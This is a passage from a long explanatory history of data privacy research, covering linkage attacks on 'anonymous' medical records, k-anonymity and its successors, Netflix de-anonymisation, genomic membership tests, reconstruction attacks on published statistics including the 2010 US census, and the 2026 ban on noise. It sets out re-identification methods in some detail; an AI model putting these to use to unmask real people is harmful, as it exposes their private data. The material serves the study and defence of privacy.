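for every sensitive item. Users must therefore not be able to rule out even one possible value. In the company of four, showing Dunn's department would violate this, because it rules out a salary of $40,000.

To do this, the system looks for dependencies that would let a user infer something about a hidden value, and hides another value in each dependency. In one example, Bobby wants to hide his hourly pay. Under one rule, he earns at most what Carrie earns, because both are faculty members in California. If the system hides Bobby's state, a user can't tell whether the rule applies. But zip code determines state, and Bobby has the same zip code as a third employee whose state is visible, so the user can recover Bobby's state and then the limit on his pay. The system therefore has to protect Bobby's state too, for instance by hiding a zip code, and it repeats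 the process until no hidden value is exposed. Finding the smallest set of values to hide is again NP-hard, so at each step the system picks the value that blocks the most inferences.

Pappachan and colleagues tested this on an artificial table of 10,000 taxpayers with ten listed dependencies. When they hid only the sensitive values, people's states of residence, a program designed to repair incomplete data recovered all of them. When their system hid additional values, the program recovered at most 14 of 90, or about 16%. That is only a little better than guessing from how often each state appeared in the visible data, which recovered 3% to 10%.

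The number of hidden values grew roughly in proportion to the number of sensitive ones. Choosing the additional values at random would have hidden 5.3 times as many. Under a weaker guarantee, which only required leaving a tenth of the possible values open, the system still hid about 85% as many values as under full deniability.

Full deniability concerns which values are possible, not how likely they are, so a user may still make a good guess. The basic version also assumes that users don't share answers and don't know which values are sensitive. Someone who knew that the system had hidden a zip code to protect Bobby's state could work out the state from that, much as a user can learn from a refusal. The guarantee covers only dependencies that someone has listed and that hold without exception. Pappachan and colleagues left out weaker correlations because including them would have made everything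 in the database depend on everything else.

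## 1997 to 2008: removing names, grouping records and inferring attributes

The designers of a multilevel database know who their users are and can control what each of them sees, but an organisation loses that control when it gives away a file. By the 1990s, many researchers and companies wanted files with one record per person because these allow far more kinds of analysis than published totals. Health agencies and other data holders often supplied such files after deleting names, addresses and phone numbers. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calls it a "common incorrect belief" that deleting these details makes the data anonymous.

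### Matching medical records to a voter list

The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, had data on about 135,000 employees and relatives, with nearly a hundred items for each medical visit. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. The records had no names, but they included each patient's zip code, birth date and sex.

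Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars. It gave the same three details for each voter, along with a name and address. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge, and his medical records were in the Commission's data. According to Sweeney's *k-Anonymity* (2002), six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his zip code. (The list could not rule out an unregistered man with the same details.)

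This is a linkage attack. The attacker identifies a record (works out whose it is) and then learns everything else in it.

A few details can be enough to identify a person because they can combine in so many ways. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, while its five zip codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates gave 365,000 combinations. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, were likely to have a unique combination of zip code, sex and birth date. Her estimate was 53% with the town in place of the zip code, and 18% with the county.

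Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, arrived at lower figures for zip code, sex and birth date: 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. The census tables give ages but not birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are equally likely on every day of the year. If $n$ people share a zip code, sex and year of birth, the chance that nobody else in the group has a given person's birthday is

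$$\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For a group of 200, the median for Americans under 50, this is 58%. Golle could not explain the gap between the two estimates because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He suspected part of the gap came from the 1990 data. The full count was not available by zip code, and the smaller sample gave ages only in five-year bands. Even by his estimate, most Americans are unique on these three details, but the share falls to 0.2% if the records give the year of birth instead of the full date.

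To name someone, an attacker also needs a source that lists the same details with a name, and public records don't cover everyone. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test by Sweeney on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them had given their birth date, sex and zip code, and she named 241 of those, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

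### Hiding each record in a group

Samarati and Sweeney proposed to prevent linkage by making the records less precise. The data holder decides which attributes, such as zip code, birth date and sex, outsiders could match with other sources. Together these attributes form the quasi-identifier. A table has $k$-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least $k$ records. The holder achieves this by replacing exact values with broader ones or removing them. Anyone who tries to match a person to the table then finds at least $k$ candidates.

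Sweeney aimed only to block links to foreseeable sources, which works only if the data holder chooses the right quasi-identifier. Citing Su and Ozsoyoglu's result for multilevel databases, she argued that a holder typically can't guarantee to stop all inferences about identity.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, show what can go wrong even then. Their invented hospital has 12 patients. It publishes only the last two columns of this table:

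| Zip code | Age | Nationality | Published zip code and age | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13053 | 28 | Russian | 130xx, under 30 | Heart disease |
| 13068 | 29 | American | 130xx, under 30 | Heart disease |
| 13068 | 21 | Japanese | 130xx, under 30 | Viral infection |
| 13053 | 23 | American | 130xx, under 30 | Viral infection |
| 14853 | 50 | Indian | 1485x, 40 or over | Cancer |
| 14853 | 55 | Russian | 1485x, 40 or over | Heart disease |
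| 14850 | 47 | American | 1485x, 40 or over | Viral infection |
| 14850 | 49 | American | 1485x, 40 or over | Viral infection |
| 13053 | 31 | American | 130xx, 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 13053 | 37 | Indian | 130xx, 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 13068 | 36 | Japanese | 130xx, 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 13068 | 35 | American | 130xx, 30 to 39 | Cancer |

Each group has four members, so the published table is 4-anonymous. Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to this hospital. She knows he is 31 and lives in zip code 13053, so his record must be one of the last four. All four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob has it without knowing which record is his. This is called a homogeneity attack.

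Alice has inferred an attribute without identifying a record. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) calls this attribute disclosure and points out that k-anonymity protects only against identity disclosure. *A-COMPASS* (2026) still distinguishes the two.

Groups whose members all have the same condition need not be rare. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and each person has one of three equally common conditions that are unrelated to age and zip code. All five members of a group have the same condition with probability $3 \times (1/3)^5 = 1/81$. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore be uniform, exposing the conditions of about 740 people.

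Background knowledge can also expose someone in a mixed group. Alice's friend Umeko is a 21-year-old Japanese woman who lives in zip code 13068. Her record must be one of the first four, so she has either heart disease or a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko almost certainly has a viral infection.

### Diversity within groups

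Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity as a repair. Each group must contain at least $\ell$ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. One way to make this precise uses entropy. If $p_s$ is the share of a group's members who have condition $s$, every group must satisfy

$$-\sum_s p_s \log p_s \ge \log \ell.$$

In the repaired table, the hospital groups its younger patients by the first four digits of their zip code instead of by age. Bob's and Umeko's new groups each have one patient with heart disease, one with a viral infection and two with cancer. Alice can still rule out heart disease for Umeko, but she can't tell whether her friend has cancer or a viral infection. In general, an attacker has to rule out at least $\ell-1$ conditions to be sure of someone's diagnosis. The hospital can therefore choose a level of protection without knowing exactly what attackers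 know.

Not all background knowledge rules out a condition for one person, though. In an example from *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007), a married couple, Charlie and Hannah, are both in hospital. Suppose the published table gives each of them a 2/5 chance of having flu, and a neighbour knows that if Hannah has it, Charlie does too. The neighbour can then exclude the case in which only Hannah has flu, so Charlie's chance rises to

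$$\frac{2/5}{1-(2/5)(3/5)} = \frac{10}{19},$$

or about 53%.

A more basic weakness is that ℓ-diversity ignores how common each value is in the whole table. Li and colleagues imagine 10,000 people tested for a virus, 1% of whom test positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results has the greatest diversity possible with two values, but it raises its members' apparent chance of being positive from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positive results and one negative raises it to 98%, yet by any measure of diversity it scores the same as a group with 49 negative results and one positive.

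### Closeness to the whole table

Their own rule, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to be within a threshold distance $t$ of its distribution in the whole table. For the virus test, the distance is the difference between the shares of positive results. The evenly split group is 0.49 away from the table, so a threshold of 0.1 would forbid it.

For numbers such as salaries, they measure the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a table lists nine salaries, from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000. A group with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has three different values, but everyone in it is poorly paid. Its salaries would have to move by 3,000 on average to match the whole table, which is 0.375 of the table's range of 8,000. For a group with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000, the figure is 0.167. A threshold of 0.2 would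 permit the second group but not the first.

Li and colleagues deliberately let readers learn about the population as a whole, since that is the reason for publishing the table. (Whether such general findings can breach privacy became a separate dispute.) But their rule limits what readers learn about how the sensitive attribute varies with age or place, which is often what medical researchers want from the data.

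### Combining two safe releases

Even t-closeness can fail when two organisations publish data about the same person. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of a 28-year-old patient whose employer knows her zip code and that she recently visited two hospitals. One hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table, in which the records in her group list AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. The other publishes a 6-anonymous table, in which the records in her group list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. AIDS is the only condition in both groups, so the employer infers that she has it. Since just one record in each group lists AIDS, the employer can then identify her records.

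They tested this attack on two sets of census records, one with 30,162 people and the other with 70,187, and treated occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two random samples with 5,000 people in common, and made each sample 5-anonymous separately. They then checked which occupations appeared in both of a person's groups. Only one occupation did for about 12% of the shared people in the smaller set and about 60% in the larger. No more than four did for over 60% in the smaller set and about 95% in the larger. The larger set was more exposed partly because it distinguished 247 occupations instead of 14, so two groups were less likely to have an occupation in common by chance.

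The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Ganta and colleagues assumed that the attacker could always find a person's group, but with one grouping method, a simple guess was right for only about 70% of people. Each person also had the same occupation in both samples, whereas two hospitals may well record different diagnoses for the same patient.

Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness helped, but many people remained exposed, because two groups that each contain varied values may still share only one. Both methods also removed a great deal of detail. In the larger set, with $k=10$, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, close to 450 with ℓ-diversity added at $\ell=5$, and close to 1,300 with t-closeness at $t=0.4$.

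Sweeney had already warned that a second k-anonymous version of a table could undo the protection of the first, and advised data holders to base later versions on earlier ones. Hospitals can't follow this advice if they don't know about each other's releases. The rules were never meant for independent releases, and Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw. They show that differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit the effect of any one person's record, still protects people in such cases. The problem remains largely unsolved for other approaches. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that a statistical agency might have to cancel a planned release because of how it interacts with earlier ones, even if each was low-risk on its own.

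### Finding Netflix subscribers

k-anonymity also requires the data holder to know which attributes could identify people. In a list of the films that someone has rated, any film might do so.

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The file contained ratings and dates but no names. Netflix assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a small sample and had altered some of the data.

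Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program that scores each record by how well it matches what an attacker knows about a subscriber. Obscure films count for more than popular ones. The program reports a match only if the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second best. To test it, they took subscribers from the file and gave the program a few of their ratings, with errors:

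| What the attacker knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of which may be wrong, without dates | 84% |

So little information is enough to identify someone because people's tastes differ. For most subscribers, nobody else in the file had a closely similar list of films, even ignoring ratings and dates. Neither of Netflix's safeguards helped much. When Narayanan and Shmatikov removed the target's record from the file, the program usually reported no match instead of picking someone else's record. They also compared the records of two acquaintances with the originals, and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

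Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the attack with real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. The program matched two of them to Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second-best candidates. Nobody confirmed these matches, and the sample was too small to estimate how many people were at risk. But from one user's Netflix record, the researchers could guess at his political and religious views, which his public ratings did not reveal.

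### Detecting a person in a genetic study

An organisation can avoid both kinds of attack on individual records by publishing only averages. Geneticists thought this was safe for studies that compare many people's DNA. Human DNA varies at many known positions, and such a study might report only how common each variant is among its participants.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, developed a test for whether a particular person is in such a group. The test needs the person's own DNA profile and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position $j$, it calculates

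$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|,$$

where $Y_j$ is the frequency of a variant in the person's DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), $P_j$ is its frequency in the reference population, and $M_j$ is its frequency in the group. A positive result means that the person is closer to the group than to the reference population.

Suppose the person has two copies of a variant, so $Y_j=1$, and its frequency is 0.600 in the reference population. If the group consists of this person and 399 others who match the reference population exactly, the frequency in the group is 0.601, and $D_j$ is 0.001. Random variation would normally swamp such a small shift at one position. But the test averages over all $s$ positions and calculates

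$$T = \frac{\text{mean of } D_j}{\text{standard deviation of } D_j / \sqrt{s}}.$$

With 500,000 positions, $\sqrt{s}$ is about 707, so many tiny shifts in the same direction can add up to strong evidence.

Homer and colleagues tried the test on laboratory mixtures of DNA from two to more than 200 people. It could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. They had designed it mainly for forensic work and measured the frequencies in these mixtures rather than taking them from published studies. But the calculation needs only the frequencies, and they warned that publishing these does not hide who took part in a study. However, a reference population with different ancestry could distort the result.

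This test detects whether the target is a member of the group. The attacker already has the target's genetic data and has no individual records to identify. But if everyone in the group has a certain disease, membership also reveals the target's diagnosis. Membership can also serve as background knowledge for other attacks. For example, Alice had to know that Bob was in the hospital's table before she could infer that he had cancer.

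Dwork, Smith and colleagues call such a test "tracing" in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*. They describe it as a much more modest goal than reconstruction, which recovers a secret about nearly everyone in a dataset. Even so, it led the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, to change the rules for access to such statistics in the studies they fund.

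## 2003 to 2026: rebuilding whole databases from published totals

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that a reconstruction attack can succeed even if every answer the attacker receives is slightly wrong. They also worked out roughly how large the errors must be to prevent it.

### What the answers rule out

Suppose a hospital has records on $n$ patients. Each record contains a secret bit, which is 1 if the patient has a certain diagnosis and 0 if not. An attacker knows who the patients are and may ask how many patients in any subset have the diagnosis. The hospital adds an error of at most $E$ in either direction to each answer.

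The attacker asks for the total of every possible subset of patients, then looks for a list of $n$ bits whose total for each subset is within $E$ of the hospital's answer. The true list meets this condition. Other lists may too, but each of them is wrong about at most $4E$ patients.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a short proof. Take any list that fits. Let $M$ be the set of patients who have the diagnosis but whom the list misses, and $F$ the set of patients to whom the list wrongly gives the diagnosis. $M$ is itself a subset of the patients, so the attacker has asked about it. Its true total is $|M|$, because everyone in it has the diagnosis, while its total on the list is 0. Both totals are within $E$ of the same answer, so they can't be more than $2E$ apart:

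$$|M| - 0 \le E + E = 2E.$$

The same argument gives $|F| \le 2E$, so the list contains at most $4E$ mistakes. The attacker doesn't need to know which patients are in $M$ or $F$, because the answers about those subsets have already ruled out every list with more than $4E$ mistakes.

With 100 patients and answers that are off by up to 5, the attacker is right about at least 80 patients. Coin tosses would get about 50 right. But if only 10 patients had the diagnosis, someone who assumed that nobody had it would be right about 90 without asking anything. A high success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers revealed anything, a point that later became central to the dispute over the US census.

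The proof holds for errors from any source, including rounding and random noise, as long as no answer is off by more than $E$.

### Fewer questions and smaller errors

A hundred patients have $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, so nobody can carry out the attack in this form. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a modest multiple of $n$ questions, each about a randomly chosen subset, but it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below $\sqrt{n}$.

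The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about $d$ patients. A random subset will contain about half of them. Some of these mistakes raise the subset's total and others lower it, so they partly cancel, but chance usually leaves a difference of at least the order of $\sqrt{d}$. If this is well above $2E$, one of the questions will soon rule out the candidate. The surviving lists are therefore wrong about a number of patients at most proportional to $E^2$, which is a small share of $n$ only if $E$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. In a database of a million people, for example, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. If no answer is off by more than 100, the attacker will be wrong about on the order of 10,000 people, or 1%.

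Checking every possible list would still take far too long. The attacker instead uses linear programming, as statistical agencies do to check a pattern of suppressed cells. The program lets each person's bit take any value between 0 and 1, including fractions, which makes the search fast. It finds values that put the total for every subset asked about within $E$ of the answer, and the attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

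A statistician studying a random sample of the database would also get an error of around $\sqrt{n}$. The hospital could therefore defend itself by discarding a random half of its records, answering from the rest and doubling the counts. No attacker could recover the discarded bits from the answers. But the answers might reveal everything about the people whose records were kept, so Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues warn that preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy.

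### Why the number of answers matters

Each question in the second attack covers about half the people in the database, so none looks dangerous on its own. As with trackers, the harm comes from combining the answers. Each accurate answer rules out some candidate lists, and enough answers rule out almost every list that differs much from the truth. In their textbook on differential privacy, Dwork and Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which states that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will destroy privacy.

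To prevent this, a system has to limit how many questions it answers, however they are worded, or make its answers less accurate. A few bad answers aren't enough, because according to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, the efficient attack can still work if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong.

A reconstruction can also use ordinary counts that combine several characteristics, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday. Some statistics are safer, including simple histograms, which put each person in only one category. A system can give these strong protection with much less noise.

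### A test on a commercial system

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) tried the attack on Diffix, an Aircloak product that sits between analysts and a database. Analysts can ask any number of counting questions, and Diffix adds random noise to the answers. The noise depends on the wording of the question and on the matching records, and each extra condition in a question adds more noise. Diffix also suppresses small counts and forbids the word "or". Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found Diffix's anonymisation good enough for the GDPR.

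From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to \$5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank and tried to work out which loans had the status "C", knowing only the clients' numbers.

Their main difficulty was asking about random subsets, because a question that listed the clients one by one would have had many conditions and therefore a lot of noise. Instead, they selected clients by doing arithmetic on the client numbers. A typical question multiplied each client number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and selected the clients for whom a certain digit of the result was divisible by 5. With 25 primes, 14 powers, five digit positions and two divisors, they had 3,500 questions. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer.

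A later version of the linear program minimises the total error instead of limiting the error in each answer. It recovered the status of every loan in four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans.

In simulations with 100 records and the same amount of noise, average accuracy passed 95% after 1,150 questions and 99% after 2,050. With 2,550 questions, it fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. Each program ran in less than four seconds on a laptop.

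The attacker still had to know which clients were in the table. Later linear attacks made a similar assumption, that the attacker already knows everything about everyone except one attribute, which *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes as an important practical limitation. Cohen and Nissim partly avoided the need to know who was in the table. In a simulation of Diffix, they used the same method to find which of 100 possible client numbers were in use. It identified 11 of the 12 in use, with no false positives. Aircloak said it had since fixed the weakness by placing new restrictions on the questions.

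### Reconstructing the 2010 census

Readers of official statistics can't choose which figures an agency publishes, but it may publish so many that they don't need to. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people in the 2010 census, almost 500 per person. Many describe single census blocks, the smallest areas the bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one resident.

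Before it made the tables, the bureau swapped the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It still regarded the swapped file as confidential. It released only a 10% sample of individual records, and in that sample it named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables had neither of these protections, because statistical agencies had long assumed that totals reveal less than records do.

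Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), who were employees and contractors of the Census Bureau, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They took 34 of the published tables, containing about 5 billion figures, and tried to recover the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity in every record.

Each figure gives an equation. For example, if a table lists two Black women aged 55 to 59 on a block, the reconstruction must contain exactly two such records for that block. The solver looks for whole-number counts of each kind of record that satisfy all the equations. Two of the tables together give the number of men and women in each of 38 age bands on every block, so the solver only has to work out each record's race and ethnicity, and the exact age within the wider bands.

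One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that four were White, 12 were Black and none were Hispanic. Another table, covering only White residents, lists a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. The block had only one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows of a man that age living there can learn his recorded race and ethnicity from the matching record. The same method works for the other 15 records.

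Nationwide, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the original census responses on all five characteristics when ages in the same band counted as equal, and 46.6% matched when ages had to be exact. The swapped file matched 96.4% of the responses, so swapping had changed relatively little.

### Putting names to the records

The reconstructed records have no names, but an attacker can add them by linkage, as Sweeney did with the voter list. The attacker matches the records by block, sex and age to a file of named people, then assumes that each matched person has the race and ethnicity in the record. Abowd and colleagues compared the results with people's real responses.

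They used two such files. One combined data that the bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and only 37% of its records placed the right person on the right block with the right sex and age band. The other took these details from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. The attack produced 166 million proposed matches with the commercial file, of which 68 million (41%) were correct. With the census file, it produced 268 million, of which 209 million (78%) were correct.

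### How much is ordinary prediction?

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2022) examined earlier results from the same project and argued that most of the matches would be expected by chance. Neighbours in the United States often have the same race, so someone who knows only the most common race on a block can usually guess a resident's race correctly.

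Abowd and colleagues checked this by replacing the reconstructed race and ethnicity with guesses. One strategy always guesses the most common combination on the block. The other guesses at random, in proportion to how common each combination is. The table gives the percentage of proposed matches that were right:

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, better file | Most vulnerable, commercial file | Most vulnerable, better file |
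|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Most common on the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

For the population as a whole, the critics were right. With the commercial file, guessing the most common combination did slightly better than the reconstruction, and with the better file it did almost as well. The tens of millions of correct matches are therefore not evidence of tens of millions of disclosures.

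Abowd and colleagues reply that guessing works only for people who resemble their neighbours. They therefore looked at the 3.4 million people for whom it should fail. Each of them differs from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, is the only person there with their combination of sex and age band, and lives on a block where only one reconstruction fits the tables. If such a person's record had not been in the census, the tables would have contained nothing about them for the attacker to find. With the better file, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of these people, and 2.3 million of those matches were correct.

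The 95% in the table is the accuracy of those matches. The attack found no match for the other 950,000 or so people in the group, because the swapped file had no suitable record on their block. It therefore got the right answer for about 68% of the group, and those people make up less than 1% of the US population. With the commercial file, it got the right answer for 560,000 people.

A real attacker might also be wrong more often than these figures suggest. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential responses to decide who belonged in the vulnerable group, and for the commercial file they counted only people whom it placed on the right block. An attacker who saw a reconstructed record that differed from its neighbours couldn't tell whether swapping had moved it from another block, or whether the person with the matching name had moved away. Still, the gap between 95% and 20% is far too large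 for ordinary prediction to explain. The attack also made smaller but substantial gains for a much larger group, the roughly 24 million people who lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from the most common race and ethnicity there. More than half of the matches it proposed for them were right.

Abowd and colleagues also dispute how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. They say this method let a common type of record match many people, while their own used each record only once.

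Abowd and colleagues chose race as an illustration, though many people don't consider theirs a secret. They warn that a larger attack, which they didn't test, could use other census tables to reveal that someone is in a same-sex marriage, has an adopted child or has more people living in their home than the lease allows.

### How many reconstructions fit the tables?

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. The bureau had used only one of them, so another reconstruction could easily refute its matches.

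Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could change from one possible reconstruction to another, again with ages in bands. That share was zero for 70% of blocks, which have 97 million residents. Only one set of records fits the tables for those blocks, and an attacker can establish this without any confidential data. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records in their reconstruction can differ from the swapped file.

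Both claims can be true. About 1.9 million blocks have more than one solution. Even if each had only two, there would be 2 to the power of 1.9 million possible national reconstructions, although most records would be the same in all of them. The number of solutions is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain an attacker is about any one person.

In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023), Dick, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to identify which reconstructed records are most likely to be real. Their attack produces many reconstructions from different random starting points and ranks each record by how often it appears. An attacker can then concentrate on the records at the top of the list. The attack did considerably better than someone could by knowing only the general make-up of the population.

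The dispute continued with *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), which accepts that simple arithmetic on a few tables can reconstruct most blocks but suggests that the bureau switched to age bands because exact ages were too hard to recover. It also finds a logical fallacy in how the bureau confirmed its matches. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is some evidence that the older methods worked, although anyone who made such an attack for private purposes would have little reason to publish it.

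### Noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the bureau replaced its main protection with random noise, using a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues tested it by applying it to the 2010 responses and repeating their attack. They also tested swapping at two different rates. The last column shows how often the attack's matches for the most vulnerable people were right, using the better file:

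| Protection | Reconstructed records that agree with the responses (age bands) | Correct matches among the most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as random guessing, and the attack proposed a match for only a fifth of the vulnerable people. Swapping half of all households gave much weaker protection and, on most measures, far less accurate statistics.

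The bureau could also have returned to suppression, which it had used in 1980. Abowd and colleagues calculated that the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables for redistricting, the redrawing of voting districts. States have to build districts with nearly equal populations out of blocks, which they can't do if most of the figures are missing. The rules still wouldn't have guaranteed protection against reconstruction, because they didn't include complementary suppression.

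The noise also makes the data less accurate, especially for the smallest areas. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, the 2020 method adds random error to every population count below the state level. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the records from the 2020 system agreed with the real responses, compared with 76% on blocks with at least 1,000. Kenny and colleagues warned in 2021, after studying trial data, that the noise could distort analyses of voting districts. Abowd and colleagues cite other work from 2021 and 2022 that found the figures fit for redistricting and about as useful for it as swapped data. Both may be partly right, because errors on single blocks tend to cancel out when a state combines hundreds of them into a district, but this doesn't help someone studying a village.

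### The 2026 ban on noise

The critics eventually prevailed. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* prohibited the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistical product. The agencies must instead prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, grouping categories or giving ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

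According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the bureau can't return to its 2010 method either. The bureau attributes the change to concerns about accuracy and trust, and says it does not affect products already published, including the 2020 census.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), an open letter by Dwork and other researchers in the field, attributes the order to politics and argues that coarsening can fail even in simple cases. In one example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing a figure about a single business, the bureau publishes only the total number of employees in each town's two businesses, in the two breweries and in the two bottling companies. These four totals don't determine the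 figure for any single business, for the same reason that hiding four cells at the corners of a rectangle protects a table.

But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are both publicly owned. Suppose the bureau also publishes their combined total of 20 employees, and that the two breweries have 32 employees and the two South Bend businesses have 28. Adding 20 and 32 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting 28 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The figures for the other three businesses then follow, so the extra total reveals every figure even though each total looks harmless on its own.

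In terms of Dinur and Nissim's result, the order lets the bureau make its figures less accurate only by rounding them; otherwise it has to publish fewer. The bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce how much it publishes and in how much detail, especially about small areas and small groups. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the change as a move towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau's own simulated attacks had shown to be insufficient. At a conference in August 2026, however, the bureau's leaders said that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*).

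The order doesn't change the Census Act, which still forbids the bureau to publish anything that could let a reader identify the data a particular person supplied. A challenge to the 2020 methods has reached the Supreme Court. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the plaintiffs claim that the bureau's use of differential privacy and its way of filling in missing data about people in shared accommodation, such as dormitories, were both unconstitutional. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a new version in July because they lacked standing. The docket of the appeal, the Supreme Court's *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), shows that the federal government asked the justices in October to uphold the dismissal, although it had already banned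 noise. The justices were due to consider the case on November 13.

Before the order, the bureau planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. It now intends to publish trial data in mid-2027 and use public comments to help choose a replacement. The data it has to protect may also change. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports a proposal to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and to stop asking about race and ethnicity. Dropping those questions would remove the two answers that Abowd and colleagues inferred, but someone could still try to reconstruct whatever else the tables contained.

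## 2006 to 2021: which inferences count as a disclosure

Both sides in the dispute over the census attack treated guessing someone's race from the racial make-up of their block as ordinary prediction, although an older definition would have counted it as a disclosure. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls this kind of guess a "simple inference non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends readers to be able to make it.

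### Dalenius's aim

The statistician Tore Dalenius wrote in 1977 that a disclosure occurs if a release lets someone determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access to" the release. Denning's inequality expresses much the same idea in bits. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that the more familiar wording is a paraphrase by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. Their version turns the definition into the aim that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dalenius himself did not think that agencies could eliminate disclosure.

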